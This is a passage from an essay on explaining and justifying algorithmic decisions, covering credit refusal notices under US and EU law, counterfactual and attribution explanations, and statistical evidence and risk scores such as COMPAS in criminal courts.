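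Lending separates the two. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 20% chance of defaulting on a one-year loan of $10,000. The bank would earn $1,000 in interest if she repaid and lose $6,000 if she defaulted, so on average it would make

0.80 × $1,000 − 0.20 × $6,000 = −$400.

If the model's estimates have a good track record, the bank is warranted in believing that it would lose money on average by lending to applicants like the one it refused, even if nobody at the bank understands the model. But she would probably have repaid, and the bank may owe her an explanation.

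### The American duty to give specific reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal agency for these rules, publishes an official interpretation of them. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually scored and to include every principal one, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must name the real factor even when its connection with credit is unclear to her, as with the age of her car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can cite "length of residence" without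 adding that hers was too short. The duty therefore requires feature match, at least for the factors listed, but not reasoning match.

In a 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions based on complex algorithms*, the CFPB concluded that the law makes no exception for complex models, so lenders may not use one if its complexity prevents them from giving accurate reasons for a refusal. The circular describes the duty to give reasons as a way to discourage discrimination, show applicants how to improve their credit, and let them correct mistakes. These purposes mostly concern the applicant, although a corrected mistake also gives the lender better grounds for its decision.

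The agency's sample form has a checklist of common reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) warned lenders not to tick the closest item if it wasn't the real reason. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender thought the profession mattered because of its likely effect on income. Giving that reason would, like Cappelen and Dever's bridging, replace the real content with a familiar substitute. It would mislead the applicant, who might find a better-paid job in the same profession without improving her chances of a loan.

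Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) objected that lenders using new kinds of data seemed to face a stricter standard than those using traditional credit files, since the CFPB's own form uses broad phrases such as "unable to verify income". The circular contains a partial answer. Applicants may not expect a lender to consider where they shop, so a vague phrase such as "purchasing history" tells them less than one about income.

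The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, though Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the official notice as saying that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final". The circulars only explained how the agency interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which still require lenders to give reasons. The agency amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026), the main changes concern liability for policies with unequal effects, discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations challenged the changes in court on 29 October, but the dispute does not alter the duty to give reasons. A lender with an opaque model must therefore still give accurate, specific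 reasons, but can no longer rely on the circulars for the agency's view of how specific those reasons must be.

From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A customer could then find a false entry without learning how the model weighed it.

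### The European rulings

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

Credit agencies might have avoided both articles because they only calculate the score, while a bank decides on the loan. But in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The agency's duties therefore depend on how heavily the lender relies on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's finding that a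 low SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The court was concerned that treating the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision would leave a gap in legal protection.

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* points out that the ruling left open how much an agency must explain. The court took up that question in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. According to the judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good, so the information she received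 did not explain the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's account. The Court of Justice instead held that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that she can understand which of her data it used and how, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025). Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be appropriate. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

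The EU's AI Act adds other duties by classing most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, document the system, and design it so that lenders can interpret its output and people can oversee it. Lenders must also assess the system's likely effects on fundamental rights. Most of these duties bear on whether the lender is warranted in relying on the system, but Article 86 gives the applicant a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, where no other EU law already provides one. The high-risk duties for credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027, after a postponement described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

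### A refusal based on 400 variables

Suppose a lender's model adds up points for 400 variables and approves applicants who reach 600. An applicant scores 580. Regulation B lets the lender choose the main reasons by comparing her points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These are the five variables with the largest gaps:

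| Variable | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 23 | 30 |
| Card debt | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| Length of residence | 8 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Recent credit applications | 12 | 13.5 | 15 |
| Savings | 10 | 11 | 22 |

The first method gives income, card debt, length of residence and recent applications as the four main reasons. The second puts savings first and leaves out length of residence. Both lists name factors the model scored, and the regulation accepts either method.

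Neither list fully explains the refusal. If the applicants who just passed averaged 600 points, she scored 20 points lower, and the four factors on the first list account for only 8 of those points. If she had matched those applicants on all four, she would have scored 588, and the lender would still have refused her. The other 12 points come from small differences spread over 396 variables.

A counterfactual explanation tells her what would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). In outline, if *x* is her application and *f* is the model, the lender looks for a changed application, *x*′, that

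minimises *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≥ 600,

where *d* measures how different the two applications are. Suppose each extra $1,000 of income adds 2 points. The lender can then tell her, "We would have approved you if your income had been $10,000 higher." She earns only $1,500 less than the people who just passed, but her extra income would have to make up for all her other shortfalls too.

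If each $1,000 less of card debt adds 4 points, the lender would also have approved her with $5,000 less debt. Which change is smaller depends on how *d* compares income with debt. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by how much that variable typically differs among applicants. If income typically varies by $20,000 and debt by $5,000, the change in income counts as 0.5 and the change in debt as 1, so the lender would mention income, even though the applicant might find it much easier to pay off the debt. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that real actions rarely change only one variable. Someone who takes a better-paid job, for example, also shortens her time with her current employer.

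The lender's remaining option is to admit that it cannot name a reason. It might write, "You scored 580, and one in five applicants with that score defaulted. No small group of factors explains your score." This could be the most accurate of the three answers. It requires only output match, meaning that "defaulted" must refer to what the applicant thinks it does. (Cappelen and Dever's Lucie could not assume even this about "high risk".) But the applicant could not use this answer to correct an error or improve her chances, and by itself it would not satisfy Regulation B.

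The list of factors requires feature match for the variables it names. A counterfactual requires feature match only for the variables it changes, because the lender can find one by rerunning the model on an altered application. The model's internal features can remain unnamed. Neither answer requires reasoning match, since an applicant can learn that an older car lowered her score without seeing why it should.

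### Whether the stated reason is the real one

In the example, the lender can read each variable's contribution directly from the model. With a more complex model, the lender may need a second program to estimate the contributions. In a footnote to the 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that such explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximations are.

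Even an exact calculation can mislead. Suppose a model deducts 20 points from applicants who have recently changed both home and job, but nothing from those who have changed only one. Many lenders could use a method that Lundberg and Lee adapted for machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It adds the facts in every possible order and averages the effect of each. The home move costs nothing if it comes first and 20 points if it comes second, so its share is

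½ × 0 + ½ × (−20) = −10.

The job change also gets −10. But the model never deducts 10 points for anything. It deducted 20 points for the combination of the two changes, and she would have got all 20 back if either one had been absent. An applicant can understand a combination of two facts, but if the deduction depended on a particular pattern across 40 variables, there might be no accurate description short enough for her to use.

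A counterfactual avoids this problem because the lender can check it on the model itself, but it can still leave out what matters most. In a 2008 complaint that the 2023 circular cites, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a credit card company had cut people's credit limits partly because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A lender that judged loan applicants this way could truthfully tell one of them that more income would have been enough, without mentioning the pawn shop. The American duty to disclose every principal factor protects applicants better here than a single counterfactual does.

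### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a moral basis for such duties in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests to those with power over them. They need to know an institution's rules in advance so that they can plan and try to influence how it treats them, and to learn afterwards how it applied those rules so that they can contest mistakes and hold it to account. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot easily avoid. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to explanations both of what led to a decision and of what is supposed to justify it, because opacity seriously threatens this interest and explanations protect it without imposing too great a burden.

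Unlike a defendant, who has a right to due process, an applicant has no right to a loan, and she can try another lender. But if most lenders use similar scores, she can hardly avoid them. Vredenburgh's argument also supports giving applicants more than Regulation B requires, because a notice that lists only "age of automobile" doesn't justify using that factor. The lender could justify it by showing that owners of older cars had defaulted more often. That would be a reliabilist justification, and an applicant could understand it without reasoning match.

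In *No Right to an Explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg deny that people have such a right in most cases. One objection to Vredenburgh is that individual explanations may be a poor way to protect the interest she identifies. A woman can't tell from her own notice whether a lender treats women worse than men with the same finances. Someone has to compare many decisions, as Obermeyer and colleagues did to expose the bias in the hospital risk score. Regulators with access to the model and the records could do this for everyone, including people who lack the time or confidence to complain.

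This is a good reason to have audits, but they don't replace explanations. An auditor who finds that a lender treats groups equally may not notice that one applicant's file contains someone else's unpaid bill, but the applicant would recognise the mistake at once if the lender named the bill. The objection does limit what the right requires. To correct mistakes and plan ahead, the applicant needs the data, the main factors and a few realistic counterfactuals, and she could use them without following the model's whole calculation. A lender that withheld them would wrong her, but its estimate of her risk might be just as well supported.

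### Whether interpretable credit models lose accuracy

How much the right burdens lenders depends partly on whether they must give up accuracy to provide good reasons. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain credit models, using data on about 10,000 applicants for loans secured on their homes. Chen, Rudin and colleagues entered a model designed to be interpretable, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). It grouped the variables into meaningful subscales, then combined those into a risk estimate, and it was as accurate as the neural networks they compared it with. But the data had only 23 variables, most of them familiar summaries of a credit history, so the result is weak evidence about a model that finds patterns among 400 unfamiliar ones.

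Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data in *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (2015). Several were significantly more accurate than logistic regression, the industry's standard method, which adds up weighted variables much as the 400-variable model does. Lenders that use logistic regression can therefore lose accuracy, but they can recover at least some of it without an opaque model. Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues added simple rules from small decision trees to a logistic regression in *Machine learning for credit scoring* (2022). On simulated data and four real sets of loans, the result was significantly more accurate than ordinary logistic regression and competitive with a random forest, which combines many trees and is hard to interpret.

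A small loss of accuracy may still matter to a large lender. Suppose a bank makes 50,000 loans a year on the terms in the first example, and an interpretable model leads it to replace 50 borrowers who would have repaid with 50 who default. Each replacement costs the bank $7,000 (the $6,000 loss plus $1,000 in missed interest), so the total is $350,000, or $7 per loan. Many borrowers might pay $7 to be sure of a usable explanation if the bank ever refused them. A bank can estimate its own figure by training both kinds of model on its past loans, but it can't tell from those records whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

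## Criminal justice: whether accurate statistics justify a judgment about one person

A bank may refuse a loan to an applicant who would probably have repaid it, because one in five applicants with the same score defaulted. But a court may not convict a man of theft just because four in five men with the same score were thieves. Even a figure of 99 in 100 doesn't obviously justify a conviction, and philosophers of law have argued for decades about why. Their examples bear on AI because they seem to show that highly reliable evidence can fail to justify a judgment about one person.

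### The gatecrasher and the prison yard

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described this case in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid to get in. Nobody issued tickets, so no spectator can prove that he paid. The organisers sue one of them for the price of admission. A civil claim needs only to be more probable than not, and the probability that this man didn't pay is 50.1%. Hardly anyone thinks he should lose. If he did, the organisers could sue all thousand spectators in turn and win every time, even against the 499 who paid. Many people feel the same reluctance even if only ten spectators paid, which would make the probability 99%.

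The legal scholar Charles Nesson applied the problem to criminal law. In a common version of his example, 100 prisoners are in a yard when 99 attack a guard and one hides. A camera records how many took part, but the picture is too poor to show who hid. Any prisoner charged is 99% likely to be guilty. Courts that convicted all 100 would get 99 verdicts right, which may be a better record than that of ordinary trials.

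*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson 1986) describes a case in which Tice and Simonson each want the same man dead. Without knowing of each other's plans, they shoot at him at the same moment, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five. A single pellet kills him, and nobody can tell whose it was, so the probability that Tice killed him is 95%. Thomson cites a survey in which over two thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at a probability of 95% or less, yet most people would hesitate to convict Tice of murder rather than only attempted murder.

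These cases are awkward for reliabilists. Someone who believed of each prisoner that he attacked the guard would be right 99 times in 100, so simple process reliabilism implies that each belief is justified. A reliabilist can accept this and reply that a verdict requires more than a justified belief. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the statistical evidence lacks.

### Causes, sensitivity and blame

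Thomson suspects that people find statistical evidence inadequate because it lacks an appropriate causal connection with the fact in dispute. She argues that the problem isn't low probability, since an eyewitness can be less reliable than a statistic. In her main example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and six in ten of the taxis in town belong to Red Cab. That figure has no causal connection with the accident. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the fact that it was red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would help explain why one of them caused an accident. Thomson calls both kinds of evidence individualized.

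Statistics can also be individualized evidence. Suppose an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population, and a rejected applicant offers this as evidence of discrimination. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection. Thomson admits it is hard to say why a causal connection should matter if it doesn't raise the probability. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, her answer is that the connection provides a sort of guarantee that a correct verdict isn't correct by luck.

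Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, start from lotteries. If you hold one of a million tickets, you don't know that it has lost, even after the draw. If you read the winning numbers in a newspaper and yours aren't there, you do know, even if misprints and better initial odds leave the same one-in-a-million chance that you won. They explain the difference by sensitivity:

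A person's belief that *p* is sensitive if, had *p* been false, the person would most probably not have believed it.

If your lottery ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same. Similarly, a company that owns 70% of the buses in an area would still own 70% if another company's bus had caused the accident. In that case, a witness who is 70% reliable would probably have identified a different company.

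But Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake, because that could lead to more mistaken verdicts. They defend the law's suspicion of statistics by appealing to incentives. A spectator who knows that the court will go by how many people in the crowd paid is equally likely to lose a lawsuit whether or not he pays, so the threat of one gives him no reason to pay. The later paper *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* repeats the warning that the epistemic account alone doesn't justify conclusions about the law of evidence. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) reply to Michael Pardo, who thinks the legally relevant property is safety, which many philosophers require for knowledge.

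If the incentive argument is right, the reliabilist's reply looks good, because the law has a practical reason to reject evidence that may still support a justified belief. Lara Buchak's *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014) challenges this reply. In her example, someone steals your phone from a room containing only Jake and Barbara, and you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. You should be about 91% confident (10/11) that Jake took it, but you shouldn't blame him. Buchak argues that blame isn't proportional to confidence but requires believing that the person did wrong, and that statistics of this sort can justify the confidence without justifying the belief.

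### Whether the explanations tell against risk scores

A risk score uses the records of earlier defendants to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again or miss a court date. On Thomson's account, some of a score's inputs may support a judgment about one defendant while others may not. A future burglary cannot have caused anything in a defendant's file, but an untreated addiction might help cause a future one, as the party might help cause an accident, and past burglaries may have the same causes as future ones. A postcode may only mark the group that a defendant belongs to. The causal test therefore applies to each input separately, so a judge needs to know what the inputs are to apply it. Feature match helps with this, but an input the judge can name may still not be a cause.

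Scores do worse on sensitivity. Suppose a court believes, based on a defendant's age and five previous convictions, that he will reoffend. If he were going to stay out of trouble, he would probably still have the same age and convictions today, so the court would still believe he will reoffend. The same is true of a judge's own prediction from the same file, so sensitivity gives no reason to prefer the judge's prediction to the score. The incentive argument again applies differently to different inputs, since people can avoid convictions but can't change their age.

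On Buchak's account, what the court does with the score matters a great deal. Offering drug treatment to high-scoring defendants blames nobody. Adding two years to a defendant's sentence because of a predicted crime comes close to blaming him for something he hasn't done and that the court has only statistical reason to expect. Jailing a defendant before trial falls between the two, because it need not express blame but still takes away his freedom.

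Shared concepts would not fix the problem these explanations identify. Everyone can understand that 990 of 1,000 spectators didn't pay and follow the reasoning to the conclusion that this one probably didn't. The evidence has feature match and reasoning match, yet it still seems inadequate. The lesion system has neither, but its label passes Thomson's test because the mole affects the photograph, which affects the label. The label also passes the sensitivity test because an accurate system would most probably have labelled the mole "benign" if it had been harmless.

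### What *State v. Loomis* allowed

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the company kept its formula secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that the program had improperly taken his sex into account.

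The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It noted that Loomis could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers. The court held that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. They also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and they must give other reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes the scores must warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it rated minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often.

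The ban on using scores to set the length of a sentence fits Buchak's account well, but it is hard to enforce. A judge who has read "high risk" may not know whether it influenced the sentence, and an appeal court is even less likely to find out. The warnings also include no error rates, so a judge who takes them seriously still can't tell how much to discount the score.

Publishing the formula would have given Loomis a better chance of finding a mistake, and he may have had a right to see it. But publication would not have answered his complaint about group data. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use before trial, has a public formula that adds up points for nine factors, such as age and past failures to appear in court. Anyone can compute a score by hand, but the points for each factor are still based on what other defendants did.

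### How accurate COMPAS was, and at predicting what

The philosophers stipulate probabilities of 95% or 99% in their examples. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found much lower accuracy when they tested COMPAS in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They wrote short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, using seven facts from each defendant's record, including age, sex, the current charge and previous offences. Then 400 people recruited online each read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would offend again within two years.

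| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 62% |
| Majority vote of 20 people | 67% |
| COMPAS | 65% |

A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS, at 67% on the county's full set of records. Predicting that nobody would offend again would have been right about 55% of the time. The lay people had some advantage in the comparison, because they learned after each answer whether it was right. When Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment without this feedback in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), algorithms did better than people. The result for the two-input formula is now mainly of historical interest and is little evidence about newer systems, but it shows that courts were using a secret formula when a simple public one would have predicted about as well.

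All these figures measure success at predicting arrests, because the records counted a new arrest as a new offence. Suppose 40% of released defendants in each of two districts commit another crime, and police arrest 60% of them in the first district and 30% in the second. The rearrest rates are 24% and 12%, so a perfectly calibrated model will give people in the first district twice the risk score of equally dangerous people in the second. More data won't correct this, just as a better forecast of costs would not have corrected the hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

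The gap between crimes and arrests is often large. According to the FBI, American police cleared 45.5% of known violent crimes and 17.2% of known property crimes in 2019. Some arrests are also mistaken. Convictions avoid part of that problem, but Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, note that racially biased policies and forced confessions make convictions a troublesome measure of criminality too. Defenders of risk scores reply that arrests for serious violence track offending more closely than drug arrests do, because police have less discretion over whether to pursue serious violence. That is a reason to predict arrests for violence separately, as some programs do.

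This is a failure of output match, because a judge who reads "high risk of reoffending" takes the score to reflect only crime, when it reflects both crime and policing.

### Judges with and without a score

In *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested how a score affects real decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, staff computed the Public Safety Assessment for people appearing in court after an arrest. The judge received it only in cases chosen at random. The judge then decided whether to release the person on a signature alone or require cash bail, and how much. The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests.

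Providing the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The researchers found some signs that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky. It had little effect on existing racial differences.

Researchers who want to know whether the decisions improved face the same difficulty as the bank with its refused applicants, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, including Imai, found a way around part of it in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). Let *r* be the unknown share of defendants who would offend if released without cash bail. Let *b* be the share who must pay bail, and *m* the share whom the judge releases and who then offend. The share who must pay bail needlessly is

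*b* − (*r* − *m*) = *b* + *m* − *r*.

Random assignment makes *r* the same, apart from chance, with and without the score, so *r* cancels when we subtract one group's needless bail from the other's. Suppose the score led the judge to impose bail on 27% of defendants instead of 25%, while the share of defendants who were released and then offended fell from 20% to 19%. Needless bail would have risen by 2 − 1 = 1 percentage point, in exchange for the one-point fall in offending on release.

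Using this approach, the researchers found that the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail. Following the assessment automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made either with or without it. This is a better test than comparing COMPAS with online volunteers, because it measures what happens when a court uses a score. But the study covers only one county and one simple formula, and it still relies on arrests to tell who offended. The judge could have followed every step from the nine factors to the score, but this openness didn't make the formula useful, since the judge decided about as well without it.

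### Matching a face or a voice

Forensic scientists use AI for a different purpose, to help establish who committed a past crime. Durán and colleagues, who include scientists at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, defend its use in face and voice comparison. A neural network measures how similar the face in a security video, or the voice in a recording, is to the suspect's. No one can say what the network's individual parameters represent.

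The similarity score means little by itself. An expert collects pairs of images taken in conditions like those of the case, some showing the same person and some showing different people, and looks at how often each kind of pair gets a score like this one. The result is a likelihood ratio:

LR = (how common this score is among same-person pairs) / (how common it is among different-person pairs).

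A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that such a score is 1,000 times as common when the images show the same person as when they show different people. It doesn't mean that the suspect is 1,000 times as likely to be guilty as innocent. If any of 10,000 men could have been on the video and there is no other evidence, the odds that it shows the suspect start at 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 1,000 brings them to about 1 to 10, a probability of roughly 9%. Durán and colleagues therefore ask whether the expert is justified in believing the ratio, and leave the court to combine it with the other evidence.

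They apply computational reliabilism to that belief. The technical evidence includes tests on data that represent the case and a check that the ratios are the right size. The scientific evidence is the common knowledge that faces and voices differ between people, which connects the input to the output. Wu and Zhang's face classifier lacked any such connection. The social evidence includes peer review, agreed standards and the certification of experts. Experts can assess the technical evidence themselves, but judges and juries will mostly rely on the social evidence. A non-specialist can find out whether an expert is certified or whether a method has passed peer review.

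The argument is strongest when the evidence also passes the tests proposed by Thomson and by Enoch and colleagues. A face-recognition match from a video passes Thomson's test because the offender's face caused the image. It passes the other test because, had the offender been somebody else, the image would have been different and the suspect would most probably have scored lower. Neither test requires anyone to name the features the network compared.

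A high face-match score can be weaker evidence when police found the suspect by searching a large collection of photographs. Suppose different people score as high as the suspect did only once in 10,000 comparisons, and police searched a million photographs. About 100 innocent people would then score that high. An innocent suspect found this way would also look like the offender, because the search selects for resemblance. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after such a search wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a video of a shoplifter. A court needs to know about the search, which is a fact about the investigation and not about the network's concepts.

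Experts can also choose the wrong comparison data. Durán and colleagues give the example of an expert who fails to use recordings of women when the voices in the case are clearly female. This is the problem of the second scanner again, and other experts are most likely to notice it. Durán and colleagues also acknowledge that a manufacturer may keep parts of its system secret, and that the few available indicators can then have too much influence.

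Relying on social evidence, such as a method's acceptance in its field, is also risky. American courts accepted microscopic hair comparison for decades, and it had trained examiners and an established professional practice. In 2015 the FBI announced that its examiners had made erroneous statements in at least 90% of the trial transcripts it had reviewed. A judge who had relied on the field's acceptance would have been badly misled. Acceptance is good evidence of reliability only if the people who accept a method have tested it, so a court should ask for error rates as well as certificates.

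### The proposed federal rule on AI evidence

American federal courts already apply a reliability test, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, to expert witnesses, including experts who use AI. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) notes that the rule doesn't clearly apply when someone who merely "pressed the button" presents the result of a facial recognition search. In August 2025, the committee published a proposed Rule 707 that would hold such evidence to the same standard.

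Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association responded that the problem already occurs, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department disagreed. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes its letter, which said the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover AI evidence. Commenters also disagreed about whether a court should ever admit AI evidence without an expert to support it.

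The committee's revised draft falls between reliabilism and the understanding-based view. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. According to the accompanying note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that its reliability hasn't been established. The party offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert show how developers trained the system and by producing, for example, validation studies with a low error rate. The draft would not require the network's features to have names.

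The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin would fill the gap by treating AI output more like testimony. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces his proposal to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and courts would use its exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. The committee thought the hearsay rule probably didn't apply, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin doesn't need to show that AI systems make assertions, since a legislature can extend a rule for practical reasons.

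In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment until it had consulted technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the rule takes effect, it will not govern risk scores like the one in Loomis's report, because the Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, don't apply to sentencing or bail decisions.
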